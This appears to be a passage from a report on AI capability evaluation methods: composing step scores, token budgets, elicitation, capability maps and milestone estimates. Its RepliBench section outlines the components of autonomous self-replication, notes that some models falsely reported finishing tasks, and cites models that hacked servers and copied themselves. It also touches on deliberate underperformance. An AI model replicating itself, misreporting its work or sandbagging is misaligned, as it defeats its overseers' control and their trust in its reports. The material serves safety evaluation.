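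When a model fails, it helps to know how each attempt ended, because running out of time is weaker evidence of inability than submitting a wrong answer with hours to spare. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark on laying out electronic circuits, GLM-5.3 Flash ran out of time in 51 of 120 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested the effect of the time limit by giving one agent 180 minutes instead of 45 and keeping everything else the same. The agent had to write new tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. With more time, the agent's score rose most on the suite where it had been lowest, at 0.06, and its highest score was on a different suite than before, so even the order of the 45-minute scores did not correctly reflect the agent's strengths.

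### Taking the best score for each step

Suppose one team runs the same model in three scaffolds. If two steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other, the chance of completing both is the product of their success rates.

| Scaffold | Website | Payments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
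| Best score for each step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

No scaffold has the scores in the bottom row. Dropping the assumption of independence doesn't rescue the 0.81 either, because an agent can't complete both steps more often than it completes the harder one. That limits A and B to 0.3 and C to 0.6. The mistake is to take the maximum too early. In general,

max [p₁(s) × p₂(s)] ≤ max p₁(s) × max p₂(s),

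and the two sides are sure to be equal only when some scaffold is best at both steps. Wang's doctor was in the same position, with a cure for each cause but no single plan for both.

Which scaffold performs better can depend on the token budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, generating several separate solutions and keeping the best solved 80 percent of the tasks, while repeatedly revising a single solution solved 58 percent. With 5,000 tokens, the first method solved 78 percent and the second solved 93 percent. An agent with 1,000 tokens for one step of a job and 5,000 for the next would therefore do best to switch from the first method to the second between steps.

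A system that builds the website with scaffold A and then connects payments with scaffold B might succeed with probability 0.81 if the handover always worked. Let h be the probability that the handover works, meaning that B receives the files, passwords and earlier decisions in a form it can use. The system then succeeds with probability 0.81 × h. It beats scaffold C if h is above 0.36 / 0.81, or about 0.44, so even a handover that fails half the time could be worth using.

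The system also has to switch scaffolds at the right time. If it picks the better scaffold with probability r at each step, its success rate per step is 0.9r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.6r. Choosing between A and B at random, with equal probability, gives 0.6 per step and 0.36 for both steps, the same as C. With r = 0.9, the rates rise to 0.84 and about 0.71, provided the handovers work. A programmer can write the switch into the software for a familiar job like opening a shop, but on a new kind of job the system has to identify which step it is on.

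An evaluator worried about misuse can't simply dismiss the 0.81, since a misuser could build the switching system too. Building and testing the system would show whether it reaches that score.

### Separately fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular kind of task. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on building websites and another on connecting payments, and each copy becomes good at its own task. These results don't establish that the original model could be trained to do both, because each skill was shown in a different copy.

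Each result shows that a model can learn one skill within some training budget, but not that a single model can have both skills. Both rounds of fine-tuning adjust the same numerical parameters, so training the website copy on payments may damage its website skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Training a fresh copy on a mixture of both may avoid this, but it may also take more training or leave the model somewhat worse at each. The two skills might also require conflicting habits. For example, the website training could teach the agent to check everything twice, while the payment training could teach it to act before the login expires. A model with both skills would have to learn when each habit is appropriate, which neither round of training taught.

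Running the two copies side by side avoids the interference, because each keeps its own parameters. As with the switching scaffolds, the inference from parts to whole then holds again if the job divides into stages that each need only one of the skills, the copies can hand over their work, and the system calls the right copy at the right time. Someone must also be able to pay for both rounds of training and have the hardware to run both copies.

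Some jobs are harder to split between the copies. If payments fail on only one page of the shop, finding the fault may take knowledge of both the website and the payment service, and each copy is good with only one of them. The copies could send each other messages, but we can't infer much from their separate scores about whether they would find the fault that way. Even where this arrangement works, it shows that a system of two fine-tuned models can do the job, which doesn't mean that any single version could.

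### What a token budget hides

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in one simple scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. It could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was correct. When an attempt's history grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so that the model could continue.

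The researchers compared scores at the budgets that other evaluators typically use with scores at their own, larger ones:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
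| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks. That gain is for an increase from 1 to 10 million tokens, and typical budgets already cover most of that range.

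A small gain can also come from a small increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues therefore measured how steeply each score was still rising at the limit:

g = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2.

The gain g is the number of percentage points a score rises per tenfold increase in tokens. A score that rises from 60 to 63 percent over the last doubling has g = 3 / 0.301, or about 10. A g below 1 counted as a plateau. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The 1.3-point gain there came from a budget only 1.4 times as large, so g was about 9. Ten models that AISI had tested on 71 cybersecurity puzzles were all still improving at 50 million tokens. The scores of models that were still improving are lower bounds. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget, although a different scaffold or grading method might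 still have raised the scores.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised the share of successful attempts by 25 percentage points when they got feedback on whether they were right, and by 9 points when they didn't. Even without feedback, the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model couldn't have identified which one. A shop agent often has no answer key, so a record of "one attempt" should also include how many answers the model could submit and who chose between them.

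A fixed budget affects long tasks most. AISI looked at 289 software and cybersecurity tasks and compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is roughly

tokens needed = k × (human time)^α,

with α between about 0.7 and 1. Suppose α is 1 and a one-hour task takes a million tokens. With a budget of 2.5 million, an agent can finish a one-hour task with tokens to spare, but it runs out halfway through a five-hour one. On a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with less than 30 million tokens. For the best models on the cybersecurity puzzles, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon, here for 80 percent success, from about 2 hours to 14. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours.

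This matters for composed claims because a whole task is longer than any of its parts. If an agent can perform each of four steps within 5 million tokens, the results support a claim that it could complete the whole task within 20 million. They would not be contradicted if the agent failed the whole task with a budget of 5 million.

The limit can also affect which model looks better. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), OpenAI's Astra had solved about 50 percent of the scientific tasks after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable 26 percent, but Fable was ahead from about 31 minutes on. These figures come from scoring one-hour runs as if they had stopped earlier, and AISI drew its curves in a similar way. An agent that knows it has only ten minutes may work differently, so a score read off such a curve can't fully replace a run with the smaller budget.

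### When a failure gives an upper bound

In 2024 METR published guidelines on how to treat failures that remain after basic elicitation. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a software bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy remedy that would work on almost any task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious remedy. What METR called tradeoffs fall in between, since a remedy for one task may cause trouble on another. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. METR recommended that evaluators correct spurious failures even during the final test, but try to fix real ones on practice tasks and then accept whatever failures remain. It described these recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

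The guidelines let evaluators correct tradeoffs during the final test as well, which makes combining the results risky. If an evaluator gets the agent through one step by telling it to check more, and through another by telling it to check less, the two successes come from different set-ups, as with scaffolds A and B. METR's advice to use the highest-performing version of a model and scaffold prevents this only if the evaluator keeps the same version for every task.

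To check its elicitation, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial ones, Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5, and found no significant difference in time horizon. The researcher read failed runs, found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. Because Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, the researcher also tried 32 million, which barely changed the result. Starace found a large gap between scaffolds on other tasks, which is a reason not to generalise from METR's comparison. Outside evaluators also have limited time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks.

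A low score after prompting or fine-tuning is a usable upper bound if the evaluators had at least as much skill, data and computing power as anyone the claim is about, the practice tasks resembled the test, and more training or a larger budget no longer raised the score. Developers don't always show that they meet the first condition. One safety framework reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists prompting, fine-tuning and tools, but gives no evidence that the developer's efforts match those of likely misusers. If someone later publishes a better scaffold that misusers could adopt, the bound no longer holds and the evaluators have to test again.

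Prompting alone is enough when the only obstacle is a habit that a prompt can change. Fine-tuning can remove habits that persist despite prompting, but it can fail for ordinary reasons. The evaluators may have too few examples, or their examples may show how a person would do the task when the model would do better by writing a program. Training by trial and error reinforces successful attempts, so there may be nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. The model may also overfit to the training tasks and get worse at the test.

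METR's guidelines suggest trying the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure recovers the hidden skill without the password, it works at least for that skill. But success on this test can't show that the procedure would bring out a skill nobody has seen the model use.

### Rerunning the parts under one set-up

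When evaluators are unsure whether results can be combined, they can settle the question by rerunning all the parts under one set-up. They keep the model version, training, scaffold, tools, token accounting, number of attempts and human help the same for every part. The system may switch between scaffolds or fine-tuned copies if a rule built into it decides when to switch. The evaluators choose the set-up using practice tasks, before they see the final results.

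For the shop, they might build the system that switches from A to B, measure it on both steps, and use those two scores in place of the 0.9s from the separate scaffolds. Fifty runs of each step are enough to tell a true rate of 0.9 from one of 0.6 nearly always. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, the 100 runs would cost about $1,000, as much as Kapoor and colleagues spent on their single App Store experiment.

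If both scores stay near 0.9, one system has both component capabilities, and the evaluators can then test the handover. If the payment score drops to 0.5, they can no longer justify the estimate of 0.81, though a different joint set-up might still achieve it.

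## Mapping which capabilities enable which

Even when the scores for the parts of a task all come from one set-up, an evaluator must know how the parts fit together to draw a conclusion about the whole. An agent that fails one of the shop's four steps may still have another way to complete the task. A map of the task records which parts the agent needs together and which can replace one another.

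### Steps, routes and links

Take six capabilities that an evaluator could test for the shop:

- **server**: rent a server;
- **website**: deploy the shop's website on it;
- **code**: write the code that connects a payment service;
- **freelancer**: hire and brief someone to write that code;
- **platform**: set up a shop on a hosted platform with payments built in;
- **upkeep**: keep a shop running for 30 days.

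Five links connect them to the whole task:

1. code → payments
2. freelancer → payments
3. server and website and payments → open shop
4. platform → open shop
5. open shop and upkeep → run shop

An "and" inside a link means that the agent needs all the parts on the left. Two links that lead to the same capability are alternative routes, so either will do. If there are no other routes, the agent can run the shop exactly when it has

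upkeep and (platform or (server and website and (code or freelancer))).

Multiplying this out gives the smallest sufficient sets, meaning sets that are enough for the whole task but stop being enough if any member is removed:

- {platform, upkeep}
- {server, website, code, upkeep}
- {server, website, freelancer, upkeep}

An agent that passes only the platform and upkeep tests can run the shop, but an agent that passes five of the six tests can't if the one it fails is upkeep. The number of tests passed is therefore a poor guide to how close an agent is to being able to do the whole task.

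Each link above is a claim of sufficiency. Upkeep appears in all three sets, so on this map it is also necessary, but that is a stronger claim because it assumes that the map includes every route. Other capabilities only help. An agent that can write automated tests will probably deploy the website more reliably, but it can deploy it without them. Helpful capabilities change success rates, but they don't belong in a calculation of which capabilities are sufficient.

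Diagrams tend to show all of these relations with the same arrow. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a paper on an AI model for office work, uses edges only for prerequisites and leaves the choice of plan and tools open. The tree in *The Trinity* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, looks similar, but each edge only adds another capability to a combination and does not imply a dependency.

### Working out what a set of capabilities enables

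Given a map and some test results, a simple procedure finds everything the results support:

1. Start with the capabilities that the tests demonstrated.
2. Find every link whose left side is already in the set, and add its right side.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The final set is the closure of the starting set. For an agent that has demonstrated server, website, freelancer and upkeep, the procedure runs like this:

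| Round | Link used | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | freelancer → payments | payments |
| 2 | server and website and payments → open shop | open shop |
| 3 | open shop and upkeep → run shop | run shop |
| 4 | none | nothing |

The procedure has to stop, because every round except the last adds at least one capability and the map has only nine. The evaluator can apply the links in any order and get the same final set, because the procedure never removes a capability.

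That last feature is also an assumption about the world. The agent with €50 could afford a server or a web address but not both, yet a closure would include both. Such maps suit lasting skills better than resources that run out. The starting set also has to describe one system under one set-up.

If the procedure starts with only server, website and upkeep, it stops at once. The agent may still be able to run the shop, because the evaluator may not have tested it on platform. In general, the agent may lack a capability outside the closure, or may have it but not yet have demonstrated it.

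*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) gives the formal version. A capability hypergraph consists of a finite set of capabilities and a set of links (X, Y), where having everything in X enables everything in Y. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, a link can start from several points. The closure cl(A) is the smallest set that contains A and, for every link (X, Y), contains Y whenever it contains X. Spera proves that computing the closure is equivalent to running a program in a simple fragment of Datalog, a database language built from if–then rules. Each run produces a list of the links it used, so someone who doubts that the agent could run the shop can check the three links in the table one by one.

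Computing a closure is fast. With n capabilities and m links of at most k prerequisites each, the time grows in proportion to n + mk. Listing all the smallest sufficient sets can take far longer because there may be so many. If a task has ten necessary steps and two separate routes through each, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets.

Spera also reports that even checking whether a given set is minimal is coNP-complete, which would rule out any fast method unless P = NP. This looks like a mistake, because an evaluator can compute the closure of the full set, then compute it again with each member removed in turn. The set is minimal if the full set reaches the goal and none of the reduced sets does. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes eleven quick computations.

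### When harmless sets combine

Suppose some capabilities are forbidden, and call a set safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera's best-known result is that two safe sets can be unsafe together. The proof needs only three capabilities, a, b and x, where x is forbidden, and one link:

a and b → x.

The sets {a} and {b} are safe because each is its own closure. The closure of {a, b} is {a, b, x}, so {a, b} is unsafe. In the shop, one agent might be able to change a supplier's bank details and another to approve payments to suppliers. Together they can send money to an account of their choice, which neither can do alone.

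The example depends on a link that requires two capabilities together. If every link had a single prerequisite, anything the combined set could reach would also be reachable from at least one of the two sets alone. So the result matters in practice only if joint requirements are common. Spera found them in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools. An automatic rule identified many of these cases, and they involve tools that need other tools' outputs, so the figure is only a loose guide to how often one model skill requires two others.

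A further theorem from the same framework is false. *Safety as Computation* (2026) repeats it and builds on it. The theorem concerns the gain from adding a set B to the capabilities A that a system already has,

f(B) = |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|,

which is the number of capabilities that become newly available. According to the theorem, f is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns: a capability never adds more to a larger set than it adds to a smaller one.

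The three-capability example is a counterexample. Let A be empty. Then f({a}) = 1 and f({b}) = 1, but f({a, b}) = 3, because x comes with the pair. Adding b gains 1 when the system has nothing and 2 when it already has a, so returns increase. The proof relies on a result about rank functions, which measure how many members of a set are independent of one another, but the size of a closure is not always a rank function. The theorem still holds for maps in which every link has a single prerequisite.

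If returns did diminish, an evaluator could look for the most consequential additions by repeatedly choosing the capability with the largest immediate gain. This would achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible total gain. With joint requirements, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a and b together enable 100 other capabilities, while c and d each enable one. An evaluator choosing two capabilities this way will pick c and d, for a total gain of 4, while choosing a and b would have gained 102.

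The same is true of the shop map. Learning to hire a freelancer adds two capabilities (freelancer and payments) for an agent that has none, but four, including the whole task, for an agent that already has server, website and upkeep. A model can therefore gain component capabilities for a long time with little visible effect, then gain one that enables many others at once.

Evaluators can watch for this by listing the links that lack only one prerequisite. Spera calls the missing prerequisites the near-miss frontier, but his version leaves out any that would lead to a forbidden capability, which are the ones a safety evaluator most needs to see. The list also omits links that lack more than one prerequisite. If a system has neither a nor b, the only link lacks two prerequisites and the frontier is empty, even though a single round of training might supply both.

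### From a map to a set of tests

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe how capability evaluations feed into such arguments. They break the typical evaluation into four steps:

1. Draw a graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows for the dependencies or influences between them and no arrows that lead round in a circle.
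2. Choose tasks that each measure one or more of these capabilities.
3. Run the tasks, and turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task.
4. Combine these probabilities into one for the capability at the top of the graph.

Most evaluators skip some of this, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. They rarely draw the graph or write down explicit probabilities.

A graph with plain arrows also doesn't give step 4 enough information. Suppose arrows run from code and freelancer to payments, and the agent passes the code test but fails the freelancer test. The agent can get payments connected if either one is enough, but not if it needs both. Someone has to decide which the arrows mean before combining any numbers.

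Balesni and colleagues list four assumptions behind an argument that a model cannot do something. The first, capability set completeness, is that the graph includes every capability that could lead to the harm. There is no agreed way to establish this, so they recommend involving a wide range of experts and revising the graph as research advances. Another, task suite completeness, is that there are tests for every capability in the graph, or good reason to think that a model that does badly on the existing tests would also do badly on the missing ones.

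Task suite relevance means that the tasks are realistic enough for test results to predict performance in deployment. This is hardest for tasks that take a long time or involve people, and keeping a shop open for 30 days does both. Finally, sufficient elicitation means that the tests bring out close to the model's best performance, or that the evaluators know how much to adjust for the shortfall. It includes the assumption that the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

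An argument that a model *could* do the whole task also depends on a condition that isn't on this list, that the lower capabilities are jointly enough for the higher ones. Evaluators might be wrong about this even if they include every relevant capability, test all of them realistically and elicit them well.

### A worked case: RepliBench

In autonomous replication, an AI system creates copies of itself that can then spread across the internet. Testing this on the open internet would be reckless, so the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the component capabilities in closed environments, simulating outside services where possible. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers in aviation and nuclear power use to work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The institute worked backwards from replication to the capabilities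 it would require.

These fall into four domains: obtaining the model's weights (its numerical parameters), obtaining money or computing power, getting copies to run on new machines, and keeping them running. The institute divided the domains into 20 families of tasks. It counts 86 individual tasks in one place and 65 in another.

The best of the seven models it tested had a pass@10 (the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when only the hardest variants counted. Models did well when they had a clearly defined interface, such as a provider's website for renting computing power. They struggled to set up lasting deployments, and all failed the test of getting past an identity check.

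Not every failure reflected a lack of capability. Some models reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

The AI Security Institute concludes that, under its threat model, a system that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, but success on every task would not guarantee that it can. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 explains that the tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and that a system in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. RepliBench doesn't test whether a system can complete such a sequence or stay undetected throughout it.

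The report also gives newer results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at running copies on new machines and keeping them going. Like the number of passed tests in the shop example, an average success rate can't show how close a model is to doing the whole task.

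Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed evidence on systems released up to mid-2025. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they included conflicted. They also assessed seven other properties, such as persuasion and situational awareness, but did not model how the properties might work together, which they name as a limitation. Their ratings therefore don't show which properties enable others.

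By May 2026, researchers had tested a version of the whole task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), several models broke into a vulnerable server and installed working copies of themselves there, and the copies did the same to new targets. This is much stronger evidence that models can combine the necessary capabilities than any set of separate scores. It is weaker evidence about whether they could break into well-defended machines, or whether the copies could survive attempts to remove them.

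### How a map goes wrong

That experiment also shows how much a missing route can change an evaluator's conclusions. The models ran their copies on machines they had taken over, so they did not need to rent computing power or pass an identity check. An evaluator who had mapped only the commercial route would have treated failure at the identity check as a serious obstacle to replication.

Leaving out a route can make an evaluator wrongly conclude that an agent can't do a task, but it doesn't affect a conclusion that the agent can do it by another route. If the shop's evaluator forgets about hosted platforms, the other two routes are still sufficient, so a claim that the agent could run the shop by one of them is unaffected. But every sufficient set on the evaluator's list now includes server and website, so the evaluator will wrongly conclude that an agent that can't rent a server can't run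 a shop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about pathways to catastrophe. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but we can't tell much about the overall risk without examining the alternatives.

A map can also omit the skill of combining the other skills. In *CTBench* (2026), agents had to find the causes of faults in telecom networks. In many failed runs, they collected the relevant observations but confused causes with downstream symptoms or attributed the evidence to the wrong object. A map with one entry for each type of observation would have wrongly predicted success in those runs.

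Breaking a task into parts can hide this problem, because whoever divides the task does some of the coordinating. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) describes a small model that often failed to produce any readable operation when given an undivided task. Once the surrounding software chose the operation and what to apply it to, the model no longer had to put one together, so a good score on the divided task partly reflects what the software did.

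Components can also interfere with each other. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), which studies agents that write and revise their own skills, notes that a component may be correct on its own but have its effect overturned by another. It therefore evaluates the complete system and uses the components only to explain failures.

The obvious fix is to add "coordination" to the left side of each link that joins several parts. For the shop, coordination would include carrying passwords and decisions between steps and noticing when an earlier step needs redoing. This makes the link more likely to be true, but coordination is awkward to test on its own, because a test that requires the agent to coordinate all the real steps is already close to an end-to-end test.

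The remaining danger is an untested link, even one that looks almost true by definition, such as "open shop and upkeep → run shop". If the evaluators tested upkeep only on a tidy shop built by an engineer, they don't know whether the agent can maintain a shop it built itself.

In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) show how to test links between capabilities directly. They divided ten visual tasks into 46 smaller ones, mapped which depended on which, and tested 12 models that can process images as well as text. For each prerequisite, they gave the model the correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and measured how its performance on the later task changed.

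Their sufficiency score is the share of failures that disappears when the model receives one correct answer and no other help:

S = (success with that answer − success without it) / (1 − success without it).

In one example, supplying a single answer raised success on the final task from 0.27 to 0.65, which gives S = 0.38 / 0.73, or about 0.52. A matching necessity score measures the share of successes the model loses when it has been given all the correct answers and one is taken away.

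Some prerequisites mattered much more than others. Supplying the single most useful answer achieved 84 percent of the improvement that came from supplying all of them. That answer rarely belonged to the prerequisite on which the models scored worst. On tasks with about five prerequisites on average, supplying the best single answer achieved 76 percent of the full improvement, while supplying the answer to the lowest-scoring prerequisite achieved only 36 percent. Evaluators who assume that the lowest-scoring prerequisite is the bottleneck will therefore often be wrong.

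The results also cast doubt on whether a task said to require several capabilities strictly requires all of them. If it does, and a model is weak at more than one, removing the answer to one part should hurt performance a lot, and supplying only one answer should barely help. Hu and colleagues found almost no prerequisites with this pattern. The strongest models in particular often coped when one answer was missing, either because they could work it out themselves or because they didn't need it. But these were questions about images and videos, where a missing answer is easier to work around than a missing server would be in an agent's task.

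Wrong answers did more damage than missing ones when the model had correct answers to everything else. An agent completing a whole task must build on its own earlier work, including its mistakes. An evaluator testing the link from website to open shop should therefore start some runs from a flawless website and others from websites the agent built, faults included.

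## Multiplying success rates along a sequence of steps

In practice, agents succeed at a step in some runs and fail at it in others, but a capability map only marks each step as something an agent can or can't do. An evaluator with a success rate for each step needs a rule for combining those rates into one for the whole task.

A milestone is an intermediate state of a task from which an evaluator can start a test, such as "the server is running". Write M₁ to M₄ for the events that a run completes each of the shop's four steps: server, website, payments and upkeep. The conditional probability P(M₂ | M₁) is the share of runs completing the first step that also complete the second:

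P(M₂ | M₁) = P(M₁ and M₂) / P(M₁).

Multiplying both sides by P(M₁) gives P(M₁ and M₂) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁). Doing the same for the third and fourth steps gives the chain rule:

P(whole) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁, M₂) × P(M₄ | M₁, M₂, M₃).

Suppose the four rates are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. Out of 10,000 runs, 9,500 get a server, 8,550 also deploy the website, 7,695 also connect payments, and about 6,541 complete the whole task, a success rate of about 0.65.

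Multiplying the success rates is exact, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each rate comes from runs that completed all the earlier steps. A rate measured across all runs can replace this conditional rate if the steps are independent.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Suppose instead that each of the four numbers is a step's overall success rate across the same runs. The agent attempts every step in every run, because an engineer repairs any failed step before the agent continues. If the steps are independent, multiplying still gives the rate at which the agent completes all four without a repair, 0.65. Even if the evaluator doesn't know whether the steps are independent, the four numbers limit what that rate can be.

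A run can't succeed as a whole unless it succeeds at the hardest step, so the whole rate is at most 0.85. For the lower bound, count failures. The steps fail in 5, 10, 10 and 15 percent of runs. The most runs are spoiled when no run contains more than one failure, and then 40 percent of them fail. The whole rate is therefore at least 0.60. In general, for steps with overall rates p₁ to pₙ,

max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]) ≤ P(whole) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

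Both limits can be reached. In 100 runs, the 40 failures could each occur in a different run, leaving 60 successes. Or the 15 runs that fail at upkeep could include all the runs that fail at any other step, leaving 85. A shared cause of failure, such as the agent sometimes forgetting to save its passwords, pushes the rate towards 0.85.

These bounds are very wide for long tasks. If each of 20 steps has an overall success rate of 0.95, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. It would be about 0.36 if the steps were independent.

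If nobody repairs failed steps and each step needs the one before it, a run that completes the last step has completed them all. The success rate for the whole sequence is then 0.85, and multiplying would count early failures several times. A low overall rate at a late step can also mislead evaluators about which capability is weak. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing an earlier state, but in most of the failures it had never reached that state. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by reporting how many runs reached each step as well as how many completed it.

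### Starting the agent at each milestone

When a task is hard, few runs reach the later steps, so measuring their conditional success rates requires many full runs. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed a milestone method to avoid this. Evaluators fix a sequence of milestones, prepare the state the agent would be in after each one, run the agent from there to the next, and multiply the success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) reports that the 2024 study ran the agent ten times from each milestone on tasks related to self-proliferation.

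Suppose a task has two steps, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so the success rate for the whole task is 1 in 400. An evaluator who makes 100 end-to-end runs, in which the agent attempts the whole task, will see no successes about 78 percent of the time (0.9975^100 ≈ 0.78). Only about five of the runs will reach the second step. With 100 runs from the start of each step, the evaluator will probably see about five successes at each step and estimate the overall rate as 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The variance of this estimate is about 9.6 times smaller than that of the end-to-end estimate.

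The comparison slightly overstates the milestone method's advantage. If end-to-end runs stop as soon as they fail, 100 runs involve about 105 attempts at a step, whereas the milestone method uses 200. For the same number of attempts, the milestone method's variance is about five times smaller.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) gives a general proof that N runs per milestone never produce a larger variance than N end-to-end runs. The proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds exactly. If p is the success rate for the whole task, pᵢ is the rate for milestone i, and aᵢ = 1/pᵢ − 1, then dividing each variance by p² gives (1 + a₁/N) × … × (1 + aₙ/N) − 1 for the milestone method and [(1 + a₁) × … × (1 + aₙ) − 1] / N for the end-to-end method. The function f(t) = (1 + a₁t) ×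 … × (1 + aₙt) equals 1 at t = 0 and curves upwards, so between t = 0 and t = 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. At t = 1/N, this means that the milestone method's variance is no larger than the end-to-end method's.

### How uncertainty carries into the product

An estimate of 0.65 inherits the uncertainty of all four step rates. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give a first-order formula that applies here. If qᵢ is the rate at step i and mᵢ is the number of independent runs behind it, then

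(standard error of the product / product)² ≈ sum of (1 − qᵢ) / (mᵢ qᵢ) over all steps.

With 100 runs per step, the shop's four terms are 0.0005, 0.0011, 0.0011 and 0.0018. They add up to about 0.0045, whose square root is 0.067. The standard error is therefore 6.7 percent of 0.65, or about 0.044, and a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.74. With only 20 runs per step, it runs from about 0.46 to 0.85. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the prepared states were unrepresentative or that the agent could take another route.

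The formula also shows how to divide runs among the steps. A step with a rate of 0.05 contributes 19/m to the sum, while a step with a rate of 0.95 contributes about 0.05/m. For a fixed total number of runs, the total uncertainty is smallest when each step's number of runs is proportional to the square root of (1 − q)/q. The hard step should then get 19 times as many runs as the easy one.

The terms can simply be added only if the errors in the step rates are uncorrelated. Rates measured on the same tasks or from the same saved states tend to have correlated errors, so Peng and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

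Phuong and co-authors instead used a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. The initial assumption matters when there are few runs. After ten successes in ten attempts, the average estimate for a step is 11/12, so an agent that succeeded in all ten attempts at each of four steps would get an average estimate of (11/12)⁴, or about 0.71, for the whole sequence. If every attempt fails, the conclusions evaluators can draw depend on how many attempts the agent would get in deployment.

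### A test of the method

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as debugging a script and then using its output in a calculation. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which suits the method. The agents used GPT-4o or, on some of the easier tasks, GPT-3.5. Each agent made 100 end-to-end runs and 100 runs for each milestone. The researchers started later milestones from states the agent had reached in successful runs, rather than from human-written solutions.

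They scored the end-to-end runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct result for every milestone in the prescribed order. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Milestones enforced | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
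| Debugging a program | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Calculating a volume of freon | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Following clues through folders | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Modifying a script twice | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

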